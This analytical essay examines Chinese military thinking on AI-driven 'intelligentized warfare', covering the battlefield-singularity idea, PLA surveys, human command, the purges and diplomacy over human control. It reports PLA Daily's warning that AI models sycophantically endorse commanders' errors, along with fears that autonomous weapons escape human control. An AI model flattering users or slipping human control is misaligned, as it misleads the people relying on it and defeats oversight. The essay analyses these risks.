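AlphaGo did more to popularize the theory than to create it. Pang Hongliang of the National Defense University had published a book on intelligentized warfare in the early 2000s, and PLA researchers were already following the Pentagon's plans for AI and robotics. The passage Scharre translates is about the pace of combat and does not mention Go.

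Kania brought the idea to Western readers. She described it in *AlphaGo and Beyond* in June 2017, and on 28 November the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published her longer report, *Battlefield Singularity*. She attributed the idea to "certain PLA thinkers" and warned that the PLA had no agreed theory of AI in war. Her endnotes for the singularity itself all cite the same article by Chen.

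Later readers could easily miss how narrow this basis was. In September 2018, CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* said that "modern Chinese military academics" had speculated about a battlefield singularity, which sounds like a school of thought. The idea was also not especially Chinese, since the retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain had described something very similar in 2017 under the name "hyperwar".

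### An example with forty drones

Some invented numbers make Chen's argument easier to test. Suppose 40 drones attack a ship, and one officer needs 30 seconds to check each drone and approve a shot. Dealing with all 40 would take 20 minutes, but the attack lasts only five. In that time the officer can deal with ten drones, and the other 30 arrive before anyone has made a decision about them.

More generally, people can keep up only as long as

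number of targets × time per decision ≤ number of officers × length of the attack.

The ship's captain has several ways to satisfy this condition. Four officers working in parallel could just about manage, but the enemy can respond by sending 400 drones, which would take 40 officers. Software could sort the targets first and cut each decision to five seconds, so that one officer could handle 40 drones in 200 seconds and still approve every shot. Or the captain could make a single decision to let the ship's system fire at any drone that enters a certain zone, which would put the captain "on the loop" instead of "in the loop".

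Speed therefore makes human control harder to maintain, but it does not determine which decisions people must give up. The last option is also close to existing practice. Kania notes that air defence and ship-borne missile defence are already highly automated.

Air defence suits Chen's argument unusually well because it requires many similar decisions in very little time. Leaders rarely have to decide whether to open a second front or offer a ceasefire, and when they do, they often have hours or days to think about it. Chen may still be right that machines will make "most" decisions, since most decisions in a battle are small, but people would remain in charge of many of the most important ones.

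### A forecast in three phases

Takagi describes a 2023 forecast in *PLA Daily* of how AI would take over battlefield decisions. Sheng and colleagues offered a newer sequence for that shift in November 2026.

| | Forecast from 2023 | Sheng and colleagues, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First phase | AI advises. A commander asks a language model about similar wars in history. | AI improves separate parts of the force, whose structure stays the same. |
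| Second phase | AI plans. Given the commander's guidance, it writes reconnaissance plans, firing plans and even whole operational plans. | AI becomes indispensable, and the force reorganizes around it, with flatter command and partial autonomy. |
| Third phase | AI takes part in everything from planning to combat and dominates battlefield decisions. | The force senses, decides and adapts by itself, under human rules and supervision. |

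The 2023 forecast treats the third phase as likely, partly because AI had outscored 90 percent of candidates in the American bar exam and 99 percent in a biology olympiad. On this reasoning, it had a good chance of surpassing most commanders too. Another argument is based on the game of Go. AlphaGo had learned from human games, but it lost to its successor, AlphaZero, which had learned only by playing against itself. By analogy, an AI could learn to fight future wars without studying past ones, and perhaps only another AI could then defeat it.

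Sheng and colleagues are more careful about the last phase. They expect people to move from in the loop to on the loop, and say only that they may eventually end up outside it. They deny that the last phase just means removing people, and argue that a more autonomous force needs more human rules and supervision. They still aim for a force that learns and develops by itself. The main difference from 2023 is that they give humans a permanent role in writing the rules and making the final judgments.

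Neither sequence has dates, so both are hard to prove wrong. The PLA has at least experimented with the idea behind the last phase. Stephen Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that researchers at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College had built a "virtual commander" that leads simulated wars. They confine it to the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

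### Engels, horses and overtaking on the bend

PLA authors also have a theoretical reason to expect war to change. They often quote Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, who wrote that once a new technology has military uses, it changes the way armies fight almost by necessity, "often violating the commander's will". Engels is a respectable authority in the army of a Marxist party, and the quotation helps these authors argue to conservative colleagues that there is little point in resisting the change. But Engels was writing about how armies fight, and new technology can transform tactics on both sides while leaving them as evenly matched as before.

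Another idea that Marxists associate with Engels is that gradual changes in quantity eventually produce a change in quality. Some writers in *PLA Daily* apply this to AI. They concede that today's systems are not conscious and don't understand cause and effect, but argue that with enough data and artificial neurons, new abilities can suddenly appear. They cite ChatGPT, which was trained on far more data than earlier systems and answers almost like a person. They conclude that it would be a mistake to judge AI by its current faults.

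They illustrate this with the horses of London. In the early twentieth century the city had about 300,000 horses, and nobody knew how to solve the serious problem of their manure. The problem disappeared when cars replaced the horses. They argue that many difficulties of conventional war could become irrelevant in the same way. The story is a fair warning against assuming that the future will resemble the present, but it proves very little about AI. It only works if AI is to war what the car was to transport, which is what they are trying to show.

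The theory also gives the PLA hope of overtaking the American military. In 2017, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, told the PLA to seize the chance for *wandao chaoche*, "overtaking on the bend", and warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" The metaphor is of a driver who uses a bend to pass a car that could keep its lead on a straight road. The United States spent decades building the world's best force for informatized war, and if AI makes part of that investment obsolete, China has less catching up to do.

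Liu's warning also reflects fear, because the PLA had failed to keep up with the previous revolution, in information technology. Kania found that PLA writers worried about another "generational gap".

A slogan that Takagi found in *PLA Daily* sums up this ambition: first-class armies design wars, and second-class armies respond to them. An army that chooses the form of a war can build it around its own strengths and the enemy's weaknesses. The idea behind the slogan still guides PLA theory. According to Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare*, a *PLA Daily* article from January 2026 called for planners to shape future wars instead of reacting to them, and to treat data, algorithms, networks and intelligence as decisive factors in combat.

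Past attempts to design future wars have had mixed results. Takagi points out that France had more and better tanks than Germany in 1940 but used them to support infantry. The Germans had been developing a new way to use tanks since the 1920s, when the machines were still primitive, and they won quickly. Also in the 1920s, the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet argued that bombers could win wars by themselves. Takagi notes that no country surrendered in the Second World War because of bombing alone, and that defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. Both theories looked plausible before anyone had tried them in a major war, and intelligentized warfare is at roughly that stage now.

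### The idea enters the textbooks

In 2017, Kania learned from PLA academics that some instructors at the National Defense University were just starting to mention AI in their teaching. The university's 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* gave intelligentized warfare a prominent place. In its machine translation, the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute introduces the book as a "capstone document" on China's current military strategy.

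Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, goes further and sees the textbook as a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. This is probably too strong, because the textbook is not binding policy and the 2022 Party congress still named informatized and intelligent warfare side by side. The textbook is better evidence that the idea of intelligentized warfare had become respectable than that it had replaced informatized warfare.

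Mayer also finds that the textbook presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions without handing more of them to subordinates. Sheng and colleagues instead want thousands of small decision centres that act on their own. The PLA has not settled this question. Kania described a command culture in which senior officers distrust their subordinates and like to direct small units personally. Such officers might welcome machines that let them bypass people they do not trust, or they might be just as reluctant to delegate to a machine.

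### From a game to a war

For most of the past decade, PLA theorists had few real cases of AI in a major war to study, but the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 gave them one. Liu Zhen reported in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that *PLA Daily* called the war a "turning point". The newspaper said the war was the first in which a military had used AI throughout an operation, from analysing intelligence to finding targets, planning strikes and assessing the results. It said this had "practically demonstrated and validated" the military value of AI, and urged the PLA to speed up its own AI work, especially on understanding the battlefield and giving early warning.

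Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, also noticed a marked increase in PLA writing about AI that spring, and thought the American operations had probably contributed. PLA authors increasingly described AI as central to military operations, and several connected it to a faster OODA loop. On 11 March, by contrast, the defence ministry warned against relying too heavily on AI in decisions about lethal force. The ministry was answering a question about the United States, so its warning may reflect diplomacy more than the PLA's plans.

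The war is better evidence than a board game, but it supports only part of the theory. It suggests AI can help a modern military read its data and plan strikes quickly. It does not show that AI decided the outcome, because the United States and Israel already had far stronger air forces than Iran. The war also was not fought between two militaries with advanced AI, which is the case Chinese planners presumably care about most.

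In August 2026, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian restated the theory in *China Military Science*. Zhu heads the PLA's engineering university, which specializes in communications and the command of ground forces. According to InternetUA's *Chinese Military Theorists Outline AI's Role in the Wars of the Future* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, Zhu wants the PLA to gather huge amounts of battlefield data and analyse it in real time. Algorithms would then work out the best plans, and AI would automate decisions as events unfold. Zhu also expects cognitive warfare to become the basis of advanced combat power, ahead of traditional physical warfare.

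Zhu's rank makes this more significant than an article by a junior instructor. But Zhu also says China should concentrate on hypersonic weapons and anti-ship ballistic missiles, alongside unmanned systems. Zhu argues that fairly small investments could bring China large strategic gains and unique means of deterrence. This view treats AI as part of a strong arsenal, which is compatible with sense (a) but does not require it. In the same journal, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed a more modest role for algorithms, helping commanders process information and draw up their own plans.

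### How much of the argument rests on evidence

The evidence is best for the early steps. Armies already struggle with data overload, and AI is good at sorting large amounts of data. Software that suggests options also exists. In August, Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) reported on a Chinese "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources. The unveiling shows that the PLA wants such a system for real operations, though not how well this one works.

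The evidence for swarms is weaker. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 67 small drones in formation in November 2016 and 119 the following June, and its drone expert Zhao Yanjie said that swarms would "change the rules of the game". But a peacetime formation flight does not show that a swarm would work in battle, where the enemy jams radio signals and shoots back. Scharre adds that most groups of drones in recent wars did not really cooperate, because the drones did not react to one another. In 2023 he expected small swarms to become common soon, but thought that armies organized entirely around swarming were probably decades away, "if at all". AI has improved a great deal since then, so his timetable may be too slow.

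The claim that machines will outthink commanders depends most heavily on evidence from games. Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and the winner is clear. AlphaZero could play against itself millions of times because a computer can reproduce Go perfectly. Nobody can simulate a war that accurately, because they would have to guess how enemy soldiers, politicians and untested weapons would behave. An AI trained on a flawed simulation might become very good at winning simulated wars with strategies that would fail in a real one.

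AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol is particularly poor evidence for the battlefield singularity, which is an argument about speed. Go players take turns, so AlphaGo gained nothing by moving sooner than Lee. It won because it found better moves. The match was good evidence that machines could become excellent planners, which many people had doubted, and AI's progress since then has made this look even more likely. Examples like air defence support the singularity argument much better.

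Speed also matters only in comparison with the enemy, so if both sides have good AI, their advantages may cancel out. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance* (2020), the civilian scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong agreed with the PLA theorists that AI makes individual units more capable, lets forces work as decentralized networks and speeds up the OODA loop. But they called the result "informatized warfare based on intelligent units", which makes it an improvement on the existing stage of warfare. They also argued that AI strengthens the great powers' conventional deterrence and leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and so helps preserve the fragile balance between those powers.

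PLA theorists can reply that the balance won't last, because the side that learns faster will pull ahead. The case for sense (a) depends mainly on this claim, which is also the step with the least evidence. It requires the leading side to collect useful data during a war, improve its software within days or weeks, and do so faster than the enemy can copy the improvements or counter them. Sheng and colleagues assert that the gap will grow, but give no example of a war in which it did.

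Few PLA authors go as far as Chen Hanghui, and the singularity is a minority position as a general view of command. A milder view, that machines must act alone in a few very fast kinds of combat, is common. Some authors have gone further than Chen. In January 2025, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University even considered war after the arrival of AGI, in an article available in English as *PLA Daily translation: Reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. But Lim searched more than eight years of *PLA Daily* and found almost no support for replacing commanders with AI. A keyword search can miss unusual phrasing, and the newspaper prints only what the CMC allows. Still, if machine command were the PLA's accepted goal, the idea would probably appear more often in its own newspaper.

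## The PLA case that human commanders still decide wars

PLA authors who discuss command usually insist that a person must stay in charge. A *PLA Daily* article that appeared online on 3 December 2026 argues that algorithms calculate quickly, recognize patterns and process huge amounts of information, but humans understand complicated situations, see what a war is really about, make value judgments and carry the ultimate responsibility. On this view, AI is a powerful assistant, and the belief that it decides who wins battles is wrong or at least premature.

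### Why a person has to command

The oldest argument is Mao Zedong's, from 1938, that weapons are an important factor in war but people are the decisive one. Eighty years later, according to Lim, *PLA Daily* still called humans the "leading factor" however far AI advances. Doubters can cite Mao as a Party authority against Engels, whom the enthusiasts like to quote. But Mao was thinking of weapons that couldn't plan a campaign, so the doubters still need to explain why machines could never supply the judgment he expected from people.

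PLA writers who argue that human commanders still decide wars usually appeal to responsibility. A court can try a commander who kills civilians, and the Party can dismiss one who loses a battle, but neither can hold an algorithm to account. In 2025, *PLA Daily* argued that AI cannot settle who holds authority, because only a human commander can bear the risks of war. Liu Kui of the Army Command College in Nanjing concluded that, since AI models can't take responsibility, the people who use them must ask the right questions, know the models' limits and agree beforehand who is responsible for what. Chen Hanghui, who wrote about the battlefield singularity, worked at the same college, so the disagreement is not simply between institutions.

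Responsibility is a good reason to keep a human in charge, but it has little to do with who wins. Suppose two navies each require an admiral to approve every plan, and one wins because its admiral always approves what its better software proposes. That admiral is responsible for the plans, but AI decided the battle. An officer could accept everything Liu says about responsibility and still hold sense (a).

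The argument that today's AI is too unreliable for combat challenges sense (a) more directly, because software that fails in combat will not win battles. PLA authors also give more detail for this argument than for any other.

### Four surveys of Chinese military writing

Some American experts have suggested that Chinese theorists overlook AI's weaknesses. Takagi tested this against a year of military theory in *PLA Daily* and found that its writers were "deeply aware" of these weaknesses. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) had already reached a similar conclusion from specialist journals. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, draws on more recent and more technical work. Lim searched for key phrases in a far larger number of newspaper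 articles.

| Study | Material | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takagi | All of the roughly 370 theory articles in *PLA Daily* in 2023 | 132 discuss military AI |
| Bresnick | 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI, 2020–2022 | 59 discuss obstacles to building or using it |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles from 16 journals and the news media, January 2024 to July 2025 | Authors want AI throughout the force, and worry about data, training and new weaknesses |
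| Lim | More than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles, January 2018 to June 2026 | Articles asserting the commander's final authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025 |

Just over a third of the articles in Takagi's sample concerned military AI. Forty recommended using it for decision-making, the use closest to a commander's own job. Twenty-seven recommended it for unmanned weapons, 14 for cognitive domain operations and ten for understanding the battlefield. Takagi did not count the warnings, and says only that "many" authors described dangers.

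Bresnick found doubts in 59 of 130 articles, or 45 percent. But Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop something as evidence that China lacked it, reasoning that open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is a reasonable way to read cautious authors, but it probably counts some ordinary research proposals as doubts. PLA-affiliated authors wrote only 20 of the 59 articles. Another 16 came from the defence industry, 12 came from civilian universities, and 11 were by other authors or gave no affiliation. Some of these authors may have known little about the PLA's real systems.

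### An army without combat data

Modern AI learns from examples, and the PLA has few examples of war because China has not fought one in more than four decades. Several writers Bresnick read worried that exercises are smaller and less intense than combat, so a system trained on them might behave differently in battle. The PLA also makes poor use of the data it has. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data exists only on paper, so other parts of the force can't train their systems on it.

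Real combat would not completely solve this problem either. Many AI systems learn from labelled examples, such as thousands of photographs that a person has marked "tank" or "truck". According to one line of argument in Takagi's sample, reconnaissance and intercepted messages arrive without labels, and the enemy uses decoys and camouflage to make the wrong label look right. If a radar operator can't tell whether a contact was a warship or a decoy, nobody can use it to teach a machine the difference. The same line of argument holds that deep learning finds correlations, and that messy battlefield data will produce many false ones.

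The data shortage varies with where a system has to work. Wang and colleagues found complaints about the limits of underwater sensors and the lack of real data on complex air combat. PLA researchers suggest collecting more data, generating artificial data, and designing algorithms that can learn from small samples. Artificial data is cheap to produce, but its quality is limited by the quality of the simulation.

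Some of the other technical doubts are now out of date. Articles from 2020–2022 described AI as "weak", meaning that it could handle only narrow tasks with clear boundaries and struggled with abstract ideas. In 2023 some *PLA Daily* writers objected that ChatGPT could not be updated in real time. Current models reason far better and can read new reports as they arrive. But better reasoning does not give the PLA combat records, so the complaint about data has held up better.

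### Trust, testing and broken links

Officers also have to know when to trust AI. Many of the writers Bresnick read called AI a "black box" and feared that commanders would not trust recommendations they couldn't explain. Others worried that officers would rely on AI too much.

Testing should help, but nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation a war might produce. A drone that works alone may fail as part of a swarm, so engineers have to test the whole group as well as each machine. Several authors complained that the PLA lacked common standards for such tests, for data and for the weapons' design. Without these standards, two units could buy excellent systems that cannot work together.

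Communications are another weak point. Drones send back more and more video, and military links often lack the capacity to carry it. An enemy can also jam those links, and radio hardly works under water. The enthusiasts' plans for swarms and deep-sea attacks both depend on machines staying connected.

These doubts support different policies. Unreliable AI is a reason to keep humans closely involved, but unreliable communication links are a reason to let a drone act alone, because its operator may be unable to reach it. Some of the Chinese authors call for more autonomy for this second reason. The PLA could therefore end up with more independent weapons if it took all of their warnings seriously.

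AI also gives the enemy new things to attack. In the articles Wang and colleagues reviewed, researchers feared hidden backdoors in software, fake signals designed to fool Chinese systems, and strikes on the computing centres and power plants that support those systems. Two authors warned that AI may "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it. Wang and colleagues found many articles and news stories about AI in logistics, education and training, but only concepts for faster decision cycles and groups of cooperating machines, which matter most to the theory of intelligentized war.

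Most of the writers Bresnick studied believed that the United States was ahead. A group at Tsinghua University called Chinese military AI "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thought was probably an overstatement. Researchers may also say their country is behind to get more funding.

### Wars that start or spread by accident

Some PLA authors worry more about escalation than about battlefield failure. Takagi found warnings in *PLA Daily* that unmanned weapons could escape human control, strike first without anyone intending it, or break the laws of war. Military operations could also move faster than political leaders can decide, so a crisis could escalate without anyone choosing it. The faster decision cycle that enthusiasts often cite as an advantage helps commanders win battles, but it may also make it harder for leaders to stop the fighting.

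Most of the scholars Bresnick cites expected AI and related technologies to harm strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear powers have little reason to strike first. Some feared cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Others warned against using AI that nobody can explain in nuclear early warning, where leaders could mistake a false alarm for a real missile attack.

Wang and colleagues, however, found little about escalation or uncontrolled AI in their more recent sample. They suggest that PLA researchers may lack interest in these risks, discuss them only in secret journals or leave them to civilians. A simpler explanation is that the two studies used different material. Bresnick searched for articles that combined AI with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which was likely to turn up authors who worry about escalation. Wang and colleagues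 relied heavily on engineering journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, which are less likely to cover the subject. The studies therefore don't show that the PLA became less worried between 2022 and 2024.

In one exception in the RAND sample, Shi Haiming of the National University of Defense Technology and two co-authors warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country", a standard Chinese label for the United States, to intervene abroad. They present the danger mainly as something an American government might cause. Chinese authors can sincerely worry about escalation and still find it convenient to blame the United States for it.

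### A machine that agrees with the commander

The case for human command depends on commanders being good at their jobs. The PLA has long had doubts about this, which it sums up in the slogan "five incapables": officers often struggle to judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make operational decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises, which together make up almost all of a commander's job.

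Many PLA authors want to solve the problem with education. They propose standard AI courses, libraries of worked examples and temporary postings to civilian projects that already use AI. Others would adapt the software to present its options according to the user's field or the amount of uncertainty. But the five incapables are also a good reason to use AI, because a decent machine may seem better than an officer who can't judge the situation alone.

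In June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned that AI models will endorse even obvious errors to please their users (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). The newspaper called this a "severe threat" as the military comes to rely more on automated systems. The fault makes it harder to combine human command with AI. It comes partly from training, because developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like being told that they are right.

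*PLA Daily* warned that generative AI could trap officers in "information cocoons", leading to miscalculation, losses and collateral damage. Suppose a commander expects the enemy to land in the north and asks an AI system to assess the coast. A model that tends to agree with its user would collect evidence for a northern landing and play down signs of a southern one. The commander would still make the final decision, as PLA doctrine requires, but would base it on a skewed assessment.

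Skeptics of AI usually want a human to check an unreliable machine, but sycophancy undermines this remedy more than most flaws do, because a sycophantic machine misleads the person checking it. A staff officer who argues with the commander would be a better safeguard, if the commander tolerates it.

### What the growth in *PLA Daily* articles shows

The official message that human commanders have final authority over AI has become more common. Lim counted 45 articles asserting it in 2018 and 153 in 2025, an increase of 240 percent. Over the same period, articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose 160 percent, from 967 to 2,513.

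The assertions grew faster than AI coverage, rising from 4.7 to 6.1 per hundred articles on AI. If they had grown at the same rate as coverage, the newspaper would have printed about 117 in 2025, some 36 fewer than it did. Lim interprets this to mean that the newspaper insists on human command more often as it writes more about intelligent warfare.

The number of articles linking AI to command is a better baseline for this increase. It roughly tripled over the same years, while the assertions grew 3.4-fold. An article on AI in command was therefore only about 13 percent more likely to contain the assertion in 2025 than in 2018. *PLA Daily* repeats the principle more often mainly because it discusses AI in command more often. Lim is right that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the principle, but these numbers are weak evidence that the PLA is defending it more firmly.

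Keyword counts also have limits that recalculating cannot fix. Neither a person nor a classifier sorted the articles individually, so an essay devoted to human command counts the same as one that praises autonomous swarms and adds a sentence about the commander. The search treated "human-in-the-loop" as one sign of the principle, although some authors use the phrase for an early stage that they expect the PLA to leave behind. Most AI articles do not make the assertion, but that does not mean their authors disagree with it, since someone writing about drone maintenance has no reason to discuss supreme command.

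Lim claims to measure only which position the institution keeps authorizing, not private belief. Officers also have an interest in that position, because arguing that commanders are irreplaceable protects their status. Lim found that arguments based on the battlefield and the chain of command outnumbered those based on Party control by more than 20 to one, but an officer protecting the profession would naturally use professional language.

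### The purge of the high command

The PLA has lost commanders of the kind these articles praise, even as it continues to publish them. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. On 21 September the state news agency Xinhua reported in *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) that the leadership had expelled both men from the Party and the armed forces. They were the last top military leaders with substantial operational experience. Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the commission, has never commanded troops in the field.

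Lim argues that Xi's distrust of his officers explains both the purge and the turn to AI, which Xi hopes will make up for what the officers lack. Lim takes the point about AI from three American analysts, who suggested in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that China's leaders may want AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

Some later events fit the argument. In August, Lim wrote that a single plenum, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, could refill the commission. The committee met for four days in October, but the commission still had only two members afterwards (Wu, 2026, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*). Xi evidently tolerates the empty seats. The purge has also reached well below the top. A War on the Rocks contributor noted that 29 of the 43 purged generals and admirals on a Pentagon list had been senior operational commanders.

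But there are several other explanations for the purges, and none of them involves AI:

- **Corruption.** The current wave began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and it has also hit executives of the state companies that build weapons.
- **Patronage.** CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* emphasizes Xi's wish to break up networks of personal loyalty and make the PLA fully obedient to the Party, even if readiness suffers for a few years.
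- **A challenge to Xi.** Official statements accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of challenging his authority. Some analysts think that they had argued with him over the pace of modernization.
- **Military autonomy.** Many scholars assume that the Party tacitly lets the PLA run part of its own affairs. Saunders (2026), in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, examines the January purge as a question of how much of this freedom Xi allows.

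The Jamestown Foundation's *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA* partly supports Lim. It describes as plausible the idea that the clash with Zhang Youxia and Liu badly damaged Xi's confidence in professional commanders. That would give Xi a new reason to like decision-support software, though this account suggests that his distrust came from a political quarrel.

The timing counts against a single cause. Xi called for military intelligentization in 2017, nearly six years before the current purges began.

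Lim's argument also conflates distrust of officers' competence with distrust of their loyalty. AI might help a loyal officer who is not very capable, but targeting software cannot make a general loyal. Xi's removal of two of his most experienced commanders makes sense if he doubted their loyalty, but very little sense if he doubted the PLA's competence. AI could help with both problems only if it allowed Xi to run operations from the centre with fewer generals, and there is no public evidence that he has given it such a role. He is also appointing new commanders. In August, CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, although acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts.

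It is easier to defend the more modest argument that Xi already wanted military AI, removed the generals for political reasons, and now has another use for AI.

### Frightened officers and bad data

Lim's best point holds whatever Xi's motives are. An officer who has watched superiors disappear has good reason to report that a unit is ready when it is not. Commanders' planning software may rely on those readiness reports, along with supply and personnel records. If the reports are false, the software will produce precise results that make the false information look objective.

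The risk from false readiness reports is greatest for decision-support tools, which would have to compensate for weak commanders. It is smaller for a program that finds ships in satellite images, which doesn't rely much on such reports. The CMC apparently knows about the false reports, since its disciplinary rules of late 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results".

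*PLA Daily* discusses AI's need for good data and the fabrication of data, but separately. Lim found some 340 articles that link AI to the quality or management of data, rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The phrase for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But no article linked the purges to false reports and those reports to military AI. Officers may not have noticed the connection, or they may have chosen not to explain in the CMC's newspaper that the CMC's chairman is spoiling the data. The second explanation seems likelier, since each half of the argument is already in print, but in either case the silence makes the problem harder to fix.

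### Human control as a diplomatic position

China has told other governments for years that humans should control weapons. At a United Nations meeting in April 2018, it supported a ban on using, but not developing, fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its very narrow definition covered only weapons that act without any human involvement from start to finish, cannot be switched off and can learn beyond what people expect. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so the proposed ban would have barely restricted China.

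When Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. For China this was an unusual joint commitment with Washington on AI and nuclear arms, but it covered only the decision itself. It did not cover the early-warning systems that inform the decision, where some Chinese scholars had feared unexplainable AI, or conventional weapons, the subject of nearly all the PLA writing on intelligentized war.

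Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced what sounded like a much broader agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. (Bessent said "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for the technology.) But in the same statement he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first promise would cover every shot by a ship's defences, while the second would cover only actions about as large as the start of an operation.

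The Chinese account mentions neither promise. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement, and does not refer to military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

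If China agreed to the narrower promise, the PLA would not have to change much. Even Sheng and colleagues expect humans to write the rules and supervise. A human could order an attack and then let machines choose targets within a set area, and Beijing could say with some justification that a person had made the major decision. The agreement would conflict with PLA writing only if it required a person to approve each strike, and no published text requires this.

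China's diplomatic position is therefore weak evidence that its leaders distrust AI. It matches what officers read in *PLA Daily*, which gives it some weight, but it also makes China look responsible and puts pressure on a military that China believes is ahead. Xi's wish to keep control would explain the position equally well. He has spent years making sure that the military obeys the Party, so he is unlikely to want weapons that nobody controls.

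### A disagreement mostly about timing

Most of these doubts don't contradict the enthusiasts. Bad data, weak networks and poor testing are reasons why AI cannot decide battles yet, and the writers who list them generally want the PLA to fix these problems and keep pursuing AI. The scholars Bresnick studied called AI a "double-edged sword" but still appeared to see it as the PLA's best chance of winning future wars. One argument in Takagi's sample even implies that human dominance could end. It holds that humans will rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future because AI cannot surpass human intelligence until the technological singularity arrives.

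The argument that a human must be responsible for decisions in war will still apply however much AI improves. Most AI enthusiasts can accept it, since they usually keep a human at the top to set the goal and be held responsible.

The two sides do contradict each other on the last phase of the 2023 forecast, in which AI dominates battlefield decisions. That same year, other authors wrote in the same newspaper that humans will always be the decisive factor in victory and defeat. *PLA Daily* has never chosen between the two predictions. On 24 October 2026, a *PLA Daily* article on military intelligentization opened with Engels's remark that technology changes warfare even against the commander's will. The article on why human wisdom is irreplaceable appeared less than six weeks later.

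The newspaper can print both views because officers who want new equipment need to hear that AI is transforming war, while those who will have to command it need to hear that they still matter. The views conflict in practice when a commander disagrees with a machine and has a minute left to act. Under the doubters' principle, the commander should overrule a machine that seems wrong, but the enthusiasts' theory implies that stopping to think may lose the battle. PLA authors have written a great deal about who should have the final say in principle, but very little about how often a commander should use that authority.

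## Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI or the wide use of AI

A government that believed in sense (c), a lasting lead for the first state to reach a very advanced AI, would want to build AGI first and would care much less about how many factories and hospitals used AI in the meantime. Most foreign specialists think Beijing cares more about the wide use of AI than about reaching AGI first. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because the Chinese term for AGI also has a more ordinary meaning.

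### One term, two meanings

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI", a system such as ChatGPT that does many jobs, as opposed to one that only recognizes faces. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" or "for general use".

In April 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The term can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI", and the rest of the sentence fits either translation. The first suggests that China's top leaders had told the country to work towards human-level AI, while the second suggests that they had noticed chatbots and wanted Chinese companies to make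 good ones.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an imagined debate between a believer in a Chinese AGI race and a skeptic, discusses the Politburo's wording. The skeptic cites an opinion article that *People's Daily* printed a couple of months after the 2023 meeting. The article referred to the Politburo's decision, contrasted the term with "specialized AI" and explained it as systems that can do multiple tasks. The believer answers that by February 2025 Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, was describing a transition away from "weak" AI in the same newspaper. The opinion article is better evidence of what the leaders meant in 2023, since it came soon after the meeting and discussed it directly. Gao's article is better evidence of how the discussion had changed two years later.

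Chinese scholars use the term both for AI that already exists and for AI still to come. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy*, use it for existing AI, with large language models as the leading example. Tsinghua University's AI governance institute and the technology company Alibaba put it in brackets after "strong AI" in their draft report *Global AI Governance and the Chinese Approach*, which implies that it is still to come. Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024), in *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, say that the danger of human extinction depends on achieving it, and their English abstract translates the term as "artificial general intelligence".

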